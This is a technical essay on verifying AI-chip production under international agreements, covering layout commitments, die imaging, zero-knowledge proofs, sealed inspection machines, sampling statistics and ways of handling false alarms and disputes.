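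Anonymous labels give limited protection because each one always stands for the same cell, as in a simple substitution cipher. Someone decoding them can start with the most common labels and use the cell widths as further clues. Photographs of the die make this much easier, because someone who knows the library can recognise one cell and so identify every other cell with the same label. ChipSuite already includes a module that finds the best match for a cell image in a library of templates.

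Dorschel and colleagues needed only these files and images to find the look-alike cells in four libraries. They name the cells' functions, but they may not have needed to decode the labels, because they built their own processor layouts with the same libraries. A factory often supplies the library, so a chip designer who discloses such data may also expose the factory's secrets.

The reduced file does not show how the cells connect. Placement software tends to put connected cells close together, so the cells' positions give some hints about the connections, but hardly enough to rebuild a circuit.

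Anonymity also makes the file less useful to the inspector. An anonymous file can show that a factory is still making the same product, but it gives experts little help in judging what the product is.

A party could weaken the comparison by using too many labels. If every cell had its own label, the software would have nothing to compare it with, and every cell would pass. An inspector should expect a few hundred types at most, nearly all with many copies, and ask about any type with few copies. Some rare types are genuine, such as the two cell types that look most alike on the 65 nm chip, one of which occurs only three times and the other only twice.

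### Registering a layout without handing it over

A party that discloses only selected regions must not be able to redraw them after learning which ones the inspector wants. A commitment scheme prevents this by fixing the whole layout in advance. The scheme uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Any change to the file gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash or work back from a hash to the file.

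Here is a small example, in which H stands for the hash function:

1. The owner splits the layout into four tiles, A, B, C and D, and attaches a long random number to each.
2. The owner hashes each tile together with its random number, which gives the hashes a, b, c and d.
3. The owner hashes these in pairs, e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d), and then combines the results into r = H(e, f). The owner registers only r.
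4. The inspector takes custody of a die and picks tile C.
5. The owner hands over tile C, its random number, and the hashes d and e.
6. The inspector calculates c from the tile, then f from c and d, and then r from e and f. If the result equals the registered r, tile C has not changed since registration.

The inspector can then compare tile C with a photograph of that part of the die, and learns nothing useful about A, B or D. Some tiles are easy to guess, so without the random numbers an inspector could hash a tile full of filler cells, or a common memory block, and see whether the result matched one of the hashes.

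The method works well for large chips. An 800 mm² die has eight million tiles 10 micrometres wide, but pairing them up takes only 23 rounds, so the owner sends at most 23 hashes with each opened tile, or 736 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Opening 300 tiles, enough for a good chance of finding a large changed block, would require about 220 kilobytes of hashes plus the tiles.

A cell that crosses a tile boundary should appear in both tiles. The labels have to mean the same thing in every tile, because one tile holds only about 150 cells at the density of the 28 nm chip, too few to provide templates for a whole library. The agreement should treat a refusal to open a tile as a mismatch. Otherwise, a party could hide an undeclared block by calling it confidential.

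Arms control researchers have proposed similar schemes. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) describes how North Korea could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites and reveal it gradually. Each message contains some readable data and the hash of the next, more detailed message. It also includes a random number from the inspectors, so North Korea cannot reuse an old commitment. If inspectors suspect a site, North Korea can prove whether the list includes it.

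A chip layout could have similar levels. The party might reveal the die size first, then the floor plan, then cell positions in selected tiles, and the full drawings only in a dispute. Since one registered hash would cover all the levels, the party couldn't adjust the detailed ones to fit what the inspector had already found.

Rival states may not trust the same hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) therefore combines one from the American SHA family with one from the Russian GOST family. In a simple version of this idea, a party would register both hashes of its file. It could then change the file unnoticed only by finding a different one that matches both hashes. An agreement on AI chips could pair an American standard with a Chinese one.

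### Why a photograph cannot be checked against a hash

The laboratory cannot check a tile by hashing a photograph of it and comparing the result with the registered hash. Two hashes match only if their inputs are identical in every bit, and two photographs of the same spot differ in noise, brightness and position. Changing even one pixel gives an unrelated hash, so the comparison cannot distinguish a nearly perfect match from the wrong chip.

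Engineers have a similar problem when they derive a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Bellemare (2024) explains in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that heat and voltage add noise to these readings, so the design has to remove the noise before using them as a key.

A laboratory could try something similar by turning the photograph into a list of cells, with positions rounded to the layout's grid, and hashing the list. If the software misidentified one cell in 4,100, about the false-alarm rate on the 28 nm chip, it would get all 150 cells in a small tile right about 96% of the time. But identifying a cell without a declared label is harder than checking one, so the real error rate would probably be higher.

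The laboratory would also need the party's labels, its exact file format and the tile's random number. If the hashes differed, nobody could tell whether one cell was wrong or all of them. It is much simpler for the party to open the tile and let software compare the shapes.

### Whoever photographs the die sees the design

Keeping the file secret gives a party little protection if the inspector can photograph its whole chip. Images of the transistor layer show the position and appearance of every cell, which is roughly what the reduced file contains. A laboratory that also had images of all the wiring layers could reconstruct the circuit. A golden chip may therefore disclose the whole circuit, even without a file.

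How much this matters depends on the product. Anyone can buy a commercial chip and take it apart, and specialised companies already publish floor plans of leading AI processors. A determined rival would learn little from photographs of such a chip that it could not find out for itself. The layout file is still worth protecting because it would save the rival months of work and contains no imaging errors. A chip that a company makes only for its own data centres is more sensitive, since rivals cannot buy one.

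A party can limit disclosure by limiting what the inspector photographs. The 300 small spots cover only 0.004% of an 800 mm² die, and images of one layer at those spots would reveal very little about the circuit. Opening the same 300 tiles of the file reveals little more. For a party with secrets to protect, agreeing on the number of spots and layers probably matters more than agreeing on a file format.

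The laboratory still has the rest of the die and could photograph more of it later, so both sides would have to watch the work, and the party would have to take back or destroy the remains. A coarse scan of the whole die would also reveal the floor plan, so both sides would have to agree on that separately.

### How to compare warheads without seeing them

Warhead inspectors also need to know that an object is genuine without learning how it works. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), US national laboratories developed template verification, in which inspectors compare each object with a "golden copy" they have already authenticated. The instruments may collect secret data, but an information protection system keeps those data from the inspectors.

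An ideal warhead verification protocol should clear every real warhead and, if the owner is honest, reveal nothing except whether the object is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) lists both requirements and adds that every such measurement depends on the template being authentic. Checking chips against a golden chip likewise depends on the golden chip being authentic.

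Some methods avoid recording secret data. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a test developed at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, in which the owner exposes films to the inverse image of the object before the test. Suppose the genuine object lets 30, 70 and 50 units of radiation through at three points. The owner first exposes the film to 70, 30 and 50 units. After the test, the film has received 100 units everywhere, so the inspector sees a uniform grey whatever the design. A fake that lets 30, 40 and 50 units through would leave a visible spot at the second point.

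A dishonest owner could prepare a film to suit the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares one film for the reference object and one for the candidate, and the inspector decides at random whether to exchange them. If the films differ, the owner has a 50% chance of going undetected in one test, but a less than 0.1% chance of going undetected in all ten tests if the procedure is repeated ten times.

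*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that tested key parts of this approach with a neutron measurement that used no electronics. A real inspection would need at least one reference warhead, which the inspector might pick from those on active delivery systems. A chip inspector could similarly pick a golden chip from a server in a working data centre, which would at least show that the party uses that chip.

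The film method itself probably would not work for chips. It relies on two objects cancelling out, but two dies made with the same masks still differ slightly along every edge. Even a tiny misalignment would reveal the wire outlines that the party wants to hide. A chip comparison needs software that tolerates small differences, so a computer has to process the secret image.

Another way to hide the design is to add an encrypting mask of unknown composition to the measurement, an approach the 2026 warhead paper describes in connection with earlier work. If a warhead lets 40% of the neutrons through at some energy and the mask lets through 50%, the detector registers 20%, the same as for a warhead at 80% and a mask at 25%. The inspectors can see that two objects give the same reading without knowing how much each object or the mask blocks. The paper also mentions related work at the China Institute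 of Atomic Energy.

### A sealed machine for chips

A sealed machine containing a microscope, a computer and the party's full layout could check the die without showing the inspector either the die or the layout. The computer would first hash the layout to confirm that it was the registered file. The machine would then photograph the chosen tiles, compare the images with the layout, report only whether each tile matched, and delete the images. The yes-or-no answers for 300 tiles would reveal almost nothing about the design. No one seems to have published such a machine for chips.

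The inspected party would worry that the machine secretly stored the images, and the inspector would worry that it always reported a match. The two sides could build several identical machines, choose one at random for the inspection and take the others apart.

The inspector could also test the machine without learning anything new, by having it compare the layout of one tile with the photograph of another. The right answer is almost always a mismatch, except in repeating blocks such as memory. Test requests must be indistinguishable from real ones to the machine. The machine must also reject any layout other than the registered one, because an inspector could otherwise submit guesses until one matched.

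False alarms are harder to deal with. Normally a person would check the images to see whether dirt caused the flag, but nobody can look at the images inside a sealed machine. The machine could report a mismatch only when many cells in a tile differ, but then it would miss single altered cells.

ChipSuite requires an operator to adjust the alignment and thresholds by eye, and the machine would also have to work without one. The two sides could probably choose most of the settings in advance, using a chip that the party does not mind showing and that comes from the same manufacturing process.

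Someone also has to trust the machine's own processor. Bellemare lists what users of a secure processor currently have to assume:

- The design is secure.
- The factory followed the design.
- Nobody learned the chip's secret key during manufacturing.
- Nobody with physical access can extract the key.
- Computations leak no secrets, for example through power use.
- Nobody can forge the chip's statements about itself.

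To confirm the second assumption, someone would have to compare the processor with its layout, which is the problem the machine was meant to solve.

The machine's processor does not need to be secret, so this is less circular than it sounds. Bellemare suggests open designs that anyone can check under a microscope. The two sides could choose a simple processor made on an old node and photograph every part of some sample chips. Such a processor would be slow, but the task is small. The 28 nm comparison took about four hours for 1.47 million cells, so 45,000 cells should take about seven minutes. A processor a hundred times slower would need about half a day.

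The microscope is a bigger problem because it contains many chips and a lot of software from its manufacturer. A shielded room with a single output could stop it from leaking images but not from faking them. For commercial chips, which anyone can photograph, the sealed machine probably wouldn't be worth the trouble.

### Proving what a secret circuit does

Even if the sealed machine worked perfectly, the inspector would only know that the die matched a file that no one on the inspector's side had read. A zero-knowledge proof might help, because it can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information it depends on.

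*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret circuit does the same thing as a public specification. For example, the specification might be a gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the secret circuit might produce the same result with two inverters and a NOR gate. The method feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares their outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. If no input makes the XOR gate output 1, the circuits are equivalent.

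The owner writes this combined circuit as a logical formula and uses ordinary software to prove that the outputs can never differ. The owner then commits to every step of that proof and shows, without revealing the steps, that each one follows from earlier ones.

A dishonest owner could try to hide a contradiction in the secret part, such as "x is true and x is false". Any conclusion would then follow, including that the circuits are equivalent. The protocol therefore also requires the owner to show that the secret formula contains no contradiction and that it shares only its inputs and outputs with the public part.

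The researchers tested 37 small circuits, with 80 gigabytes of memory for each side. The table gives some of the times, including those for a faster version that reveals more about the proof's structure.

| Circuit | Standard version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point multiplier | 27 s | 11 s |
| 4-bit multiplier | 53 s | 20 s |
| 5-bit multiplier | 424 s | 160 s |
| 6-bit multiplier | 4,125 s | 1,455 s |
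| Substitution table of the AES encryption standard | 4,951 s | 1,763 s |

Even the faster version took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary solver on the 4-bit and 5-bit multipliers. Each extra bit made the multiplier proof eight to ten times slower. If every further bit made it ten times slower, the standard version would take almost five days on an 8-bit multiplier and more than a million years on a 16-bit one.

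Shen and colleagues suggest splitting large designs into modules and proving each separately. This could suit AI processors, which repeat the same arithmetic units many times. The 8-bit floating-point result is encouraging, but the owner would also have to prove how the modules connect. The current version covers only logic without memory, and it ran out of computer memory or time on larger circuits. It also reveals the approximate number of gates, which may be acceptable in an inspection.

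More importantly, the proof covers only the formula that the owner has committed to, so the owner could commit to a formula for a harmless circuit while the factory makes a different one. To connect the proof to a chip, the owner would have to prove that the formula describes the registered layout, and a laboratory would still have to compare the layout with the die.

The protocol also needs a public specification of everything the circuit does. This is reasonable for an encryption table, but a company may want to keep the full behaviour of an AI processor secret. Proving a simpler fact might be more practical. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that hidden declarations respect treaty limits. A chip maker could perhaps prove that its hidden layout contains no more than 32 copies of a certain block, though it could avoid the count by drawing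 extra copies slightly differently.

An inspector may also want to hide what they are checking for. In *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026), a buyer checks a hidden design against a hidden requirement without a trusted third party. The buyer picks a design from the seller's catalogue without revealing which one, and the two sides then jointly run a calculation that shows the buyer only the result. The system successfully checked 12 of 13 designs.

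However, it assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they are curious about each other's secrets. A seller could get a false result by supplying a false design, as a treaty partner who cheats might do. The check also covers only a fixed number of clock cycles, so it could miss a function that becomes active later.

Joint calculations of this kind could in principle compare an inspector's photographs with a party's hidden file. This would protect the file but not the design on the die, because the inspector would already have photographs of it. Protecting that design would require a physical barrier or a limit on what the inspector photographs.

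### Sharing image software without sharing chips

Image analysis software works better when researchers train it on many chips, but the chips' owners may not want to share the images. A simple precaution is to shuffle the images. *A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels* presents its images in random order and omits those from the edges of the logic area. Each image covers about 60 by 52 micrometres and overlaps its neighbours by 10%, so stitching software could probably rejoin many of them.

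Another option is to train on artificial images. Lee and colleagues propose that a chip's owner generate these images in-house and share only the trained software. Their software did better with artificial training images than with a smaller set of real ones, but the improvement was small, with an intersection over union of 0.918 instead of 0.904. The result comes from a single chip photographed with one set of microscope settings.

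The evidence for privacy is weaker. For each real image, the researchers found the most similar artificial one and scored how much the structures in the two images overlapped, with 1 meaning identical. The highest score was 0.596, so no artificial image was a direct copy. For comparison, two unrelated patterns that each covered half of the image would score about 0.5 on average. But this test compares images pixel by pixel, so it could miss a copy that the software had shifted sideways or mirrored.

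They also found that a simple classifier could distinguish real from artificial images with 100% accuracy, and they take this as evidence of privacy. This is poor evidence, because a classifier could also perfectly separate the real images from exact copies with a small mark added in one corner, and those copies would reveal everything. The researchers acknowledge that small patches may match real ones and leave stronger mathematical guarantees to future work.

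Federated learning is a third option. Each laboratory trains the software on its own images and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) simulated nine laboratories with ten images each in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*. Federated training reached an intersection over union of 0.955, compared with 0.935 for one laboratory alone. Pooling all 90 images gave 0.957, so keeping them separate lowered the score by only 0.002.

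But the server could partly reconstruct the images from the changes. Training adjusts each of the software's internal numbers, called weights, in proportion to a gradient, which depends on the image. The server can estimate the gradient from

gradient ≈ (old weight − new weight) / learning rate

If a weight falls from 0.500 to 0.492 and the learning rate is 0.01, the gradient is about 0.8. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradients it would produce, and adjusts the image until they match the real ones.

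The reconstructed images were noisy, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.29, where 1 would mean identical. The researchers could still recognise even the worst of them, and say such images can reveal the node, the size of the vias and how the layers are arranged. They used artificial images of a 32 nm chip and assumed each laboratory trained on just one image before sending its changes. The attack is less accurate when laboratories use several images at once. Laboratories could also add noise to the changes or combine them in encrypted form, but the study did not test these defences.

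Rival states could use these methods to develop image software together without exchanging photographs of their chips, but the methods protect only the chips used for training. To inspect a new product, the laboratory still has to photograph it and compare it with a layout file or a golden chip.

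## What would a match or a mismatch show in a fab inspection?

A match would show that the photographed parts of one die agree with the registered file. It would not show that the party described the product honestly, or what the factory's other dies contain. A mismatch in a few cells would show very little, because a large chip could produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms. Disagreement across most of the die would be strong evidence that the factory made a different product.

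### What proposals for AI agreements ask of inspectors

Published proposals for monitoring chip factories, or fabs, include little detail on how inspectors would identify the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using on-site inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. They estimate that countries could set this up in less than a year if they had the political will.

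Scher and Thiergart come closer to layout comparison when they discuss on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into a chip to report on or restrict its use. They write that inspectors might need to evaluate the design of such a chip and confirm that a few randomly chosen finished chips follow it. The passage doesn't mention an imaging method or a layout file, and this check would apply only if an agreement relies on on-chip mechanisms.

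*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. AI chips would be monitored from fabrication until they are installed in a declared data centre, and production would stop at any fab where this was not possible. The article on chip production does not mention comparing dies with layouts, and it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

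Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that it is hard to tell a chip's function from the outside. They expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their matrix multiplication units and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. An inspector can see the memory stacks after opening the package. The matrix units are part of the die, so an inspector needs an image of the floor plan or access to the design to find them.

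Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the clearest request for imaging, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose fitting AI chips with a guarantee processor, a security chip that can report on or limit what the AI chip does. A random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, would undergo extensive testing, and a laboratory would image at least some of these chips in great detail to check that they match the expected design. Concern about untrusted suppliers is widely shared, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists them among the severe security challenges of relying on features built into AI chips. For ordinary production lines, Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to check that no line is making unregistered AI chips, but do not ask for imaging.

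*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that independent experts could infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking a finished chip apart. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking every AI chip from fabrication onward and, like the draft treaty, halting production at fabs that nobody can track. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects well enough and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

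*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of fabs as possible today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites earlier work by Brundage and others, who judged their highest level of assurance not yet feasible. That level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring for deception. Laboratories already take chips apart, and the judgment covers the whole package, so it does not show that destructive testing is infeasible.

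A full procedure for comparing ordinary AI chips with registered layouts still seems to be missing from the published proposals.

### What a match leaves open

Bellemare distinguishes a designer who includes a secret function from a manufacturer who changes the design during fabrication. A match is evidence only against a change by the manufacturer.

The draft treaty would give a party a reason to misdescribe its designs. It would track every sale of an AI chip but would not restrict sales of other advanced chips between members. A party could therefore register the true layout of an AI processor and call it a networking chip. Every die would match the registered layout, but the product description would be false.

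A match also cannot reveal overproduction. If a fab makes 100,000 declared AI chips and reports 80,000, all 100,000 match their layout. Inspectors have to count wafers and dies to find the unreported 20,000. The laboratory also needs to keep careful records of its samples, because a party could otherwise claim that inspectors had destroyed the missing chips. The draft treaty treats even broken AI chips as working ones until its technical body has certified their destruction.

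A match for one die also does not identify the finished product. Many AI products combine several dies and memory stacks in one package, so the same compute die could go into a small product or a much more powerful one. Inspectors would have to follow the dies through packaging, which the draft treaty also lists as a stage to monitor.

How much a match reveals about other dies depends on how the inspector chose the sample. If n dies drawn at random from a line's whole output all match, the inspector can be 95% confident that the share of other products is below

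1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten sampled dies all match the declared layout, inspectors can rule out only a mismatch rate above 26%, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 9.5% with thirty matching dies and to 1% with 300. The dies should come from many different wafers, because dies on the same wafer usually share their masks, which makes ten of them closer to a sample of one.

Aarne and Petrie calculate the chance that a sample includes at least one of a fixed number of compromised devices, using a formula like the one for random spots on a die. If 1,000 devices are compromised and the sample is one in every 1,000 devices, the chance is 63%. Aarne and Petrie would let the laboratory save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If it imaged one in ten of them, its chance of imaging a compromised device would fall to about 10%.

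These odds improve when a party needs many chips. Scher and colleagues say that frontier AI development takes thousands of AI chips. If a fab made 10,000 undeclared chips, sampling one chip in 1,000 would almost certainly catch at least one of them, and sampling one in 10,000 would still have a 63% chance. But the formula works only if the undeclared chips pass the point where inspectors draw their samples. Imaging more samples would not reveal dies that leave by another route, so cameras and inventory audits matter as much as the microscope.

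### What reading the layout would add

Reviewing the layout would test the product description, which the comparison takes for granted. Experts could look for matrix multiplication units, memory interfaces and links to other chips, and estimate how powerful the chip is. The draft treaty measures this by total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the inputs)

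A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Suppose reviewers find 100,000 units in a "networking chip" that can each do one such operation per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.5 GHz, together they perform 150 trillion operations per second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. Nvidia's H100, the treaty's reference chip, has a TPP of 15,824. The "networking chip" would count as 0.3 of an H100, and 53 of them would exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

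The layout does not show how fast the owner will clock these units or which of them are disabled, so someone would also have to run a sample chip.

To do this, reviewers need to see much more of the file than cell positions and anonymous labels. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a few experts from each country could evaluate designs under strict information security.

Reviewers should be quite good at finding large arithmetic blocks, because they take up a lot of area and repeat in a regular pattern. Small hidden functions are much harder to find. Aarne and Petrie warn that reviewers may overlook a subtle backdoor even in an open design, and recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that designers justify every choice to an international group of reviewers. That makes sense for a guarantee processor, which has to resist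 attack by governments, but reviewers need far less detail to decide whether a product is an AI chip.

If the designer and the fab are in different countries, inspectors could also compare the registered file with the fab's own copy. The designer could then register a false file without being detected only if the fab cooperated or had received a false file too. This comparison would not help against a state that controls both companies.

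### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

A mismatch can come from the photograph, a new version of the design, or the fab's routine changes to the drawn data. Each cause tends to produce a different pattern of mismatches across the die. The patterns below are inferences, since nobody seems to have published a test that combines all these causes.

| Cause | Likely pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
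| Image noise | Single cells scattered over the die | Photograph those cells again |
| Dirt or damage | A visible patch on one die | Clean the sample or open another die |
| Misplaced layout | Every cell in an image tile, or on the whole die | Repeat the alignment |
| Design revision | The same cells or blocks on every die of that version | Use the file for that version |
| Fab's changes to the data | Filler shapes, wires and contacts on every die | Use the file that includes these changes |
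| Local alteration | A few cells on every die from the altered masks | Have experts work out what the cells do |
| Substituted product | Most of the logic, across the die | Try the layouts of other products |

A design revision and a local alteration can look exactly the same. Both change a few cells on every die, and a sharper image would not distinguish them. The distinction depends on whether the party registered the change before production and whether experts consider it harmless. If a party produces a "revised" file only after the laboratory has found a mismatch, inspectors should not assume that the change was a legitimate revision.

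Some revisions would not show up in a photograph of the transistor layer. Chip designers often scatter spare gates over a die so that they can later fix a mistake by changing only the wiring. The transistor layer then matches both the old design file and the new one. This spares an honest party some false alarms, but it would also hide a harmful change to the wiring.

The fab's own changes mostly affect the metal layers, so they matter little when the laboratory compares only cells.

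### What would happen on a chip with a billion cells?

On the 28 nm test chip, the software used by Puschner and colleagues wrongly flagged 360 of 1,467,851 cells, counting both suspected added cells and suspected replacements. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce

360 / 1,467,851 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 245,000 false alarms

At the density of the test chip, a billion cells would cover about 655 mm², the size of a large AI die. If the fab had altered ten of them and the software flagged all ten, only about one flag in 24,500 would mark a real alteration. Checking all of the roughly 245,000 flags at five seconds each would take one reviewer about 340 hours. A small team could do that in a couple of weeks, but a single flagged cell would not be enough evidence to accuse a government of cheating.

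The true number could be much lower or higher, since the rates for the other three chips in the test would give anything from 10,500 to 300,000 false alarms. An estimate based on the 91 false alarms from the later via-position method at 28 nm and the original 17 for added cells would be about 74,000 in total.

Photographing the flagged cells again would remove many of the false alarms that come from noise. The cells cover only about 0.16 mm² in total, so most of the time would go into moving between them, which would take about three days at one second per move. Flags caused by dirt would remain until the laboratory cleaned the sample or opened another die. If dirt caused a third of the flags, that would leave about 82,000.

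A second die helps more because dirt and noise rarely affect the same cell twice. If flags on the two dies were completely independent, only about 60 cells would be flagged on both:

1,000,000,000 × (360 / 1,467,851)² ≈ 60

The real number would probably be higher, because some cells, such as those with few vias, are hard to recognise on every die. If a tenth of the flags on the first die recurred on the second for this reason, about 24,500 would remain.

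Requiring both dies to agree would also hide some real changes. If the software has a 50% chance of detecting a replaced cell on each die, as the 28 nm result suggests, it has only a 25% chance of detecting it on both. A change the fab made on only some dies would also look like a false alarm. A reviewer should examine a flag before dismissing it, even when the second die seems clean.

The inspector could also respond only to clusters of flags, as when checking small spots. Suppose the software divides the billion cells into a million patches of 1,000 cells each. If false alarms fell at random, about six patches would contain five or more, and almost certainly none would contain ten. With a threshold of ten, the inspector could disregard nearly all of the 245,000 flags and still find a substituted block, but would miss a cell altered on its own. Dirt or misplaced image tiles can also cause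 clusters, so the laboratory would still have to check a second die.

### A different product or a few different cells?

An inspection should be able to detect a substituted product even if the software makes many mistakes. If the laboratory checks 1,000 cells at random positions and half the cells in a different product match the file, the other half should still produce about 500 flags. The declared product would produce only about 25 flags, even if the software made 100 times as many mistakes on a FinFET chip as it did at 28 nm. The lack of a public FinFET test is therefore a much smaller problem for detecting substitution than for finding altered cells. This conclusion is still an inference, because no published test has compared a chip with the layout of a different product.

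The main danger is a mistake that affects the whole die. If the operator mirrors the layout the wrong way or shifts it by one cell, a chip that matches its declared layout will look like a substituted product. Before reporting a mismatch, the laboratory should line up landmarks such as memory blocks and the edges of the cell area. It should also try the layouts of the party's other registered products. If one fits well, the fab may have mixed up two wafers or deliberately switched products, and production records might show which. If none fits, the inspector has found an undeclared design and should then look for the matrix units and memory interfaces of an AI chip.

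A coarse scan and a few hundred small spots may be enough for these checks, with the full method needed only where there is a mismatch. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for finding tampered devices. An automated test of power use clears most devices, people examine the few it flags, and even fewer get full forensic analysis. For chips in an AI agreement, the inspector would have to use die images instead of the power test, unless they had a trusted record of how the declared product uses power.

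Finding a local alteration still requires a full scan. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would take about 2.8 years to scan a billion cells. A full scan makes more sense for Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processors, because a few altered gates could defeat such a chip's purpose and it could be small enough to photograph completely.

### When the party disputes the result

An accused party may say that the laboratory made a mistake or invented the mismatch. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post about verifying secure processors, points out that a verifier could make a false claim if the analysis destroys the chip, because others cannot easily check the conclusion. The post also raises the questions of whether a laboratory could stop halfway and use the rest of the chip as evidence, and how anyone would then prove which chip the remains came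 from.

A second laboratory can repeat the check more easily if the inspection compares only the transistor layer. The first laboratory can expose this layer from the back and photograph it without removing it, so another laboratory should be able to photograph the same die again. Both sides could record the die's markings before anyone opens it and keep it under joint seal afterwards. The inspector should also set aside several unopened dies from the same wafer. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral third-party verifiers, who could examine one of these dies without relying on the first laboratory's sample.

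The laboratory could also prove its reliability with control samples. Along with the dies from the fab, it would receive unlabeled dies, some that both sides know match the file and some from a different product. If it reported a mismatch on a matching die, the party would have good reason to reject its accusation. If it passed a die from the other product, the inspector could not rely on the matches it reported. If it correctly passed all thirty matching dies in a test, that would show with 95% confidence that it wrongly accuses an honest party less than 10% of the time.
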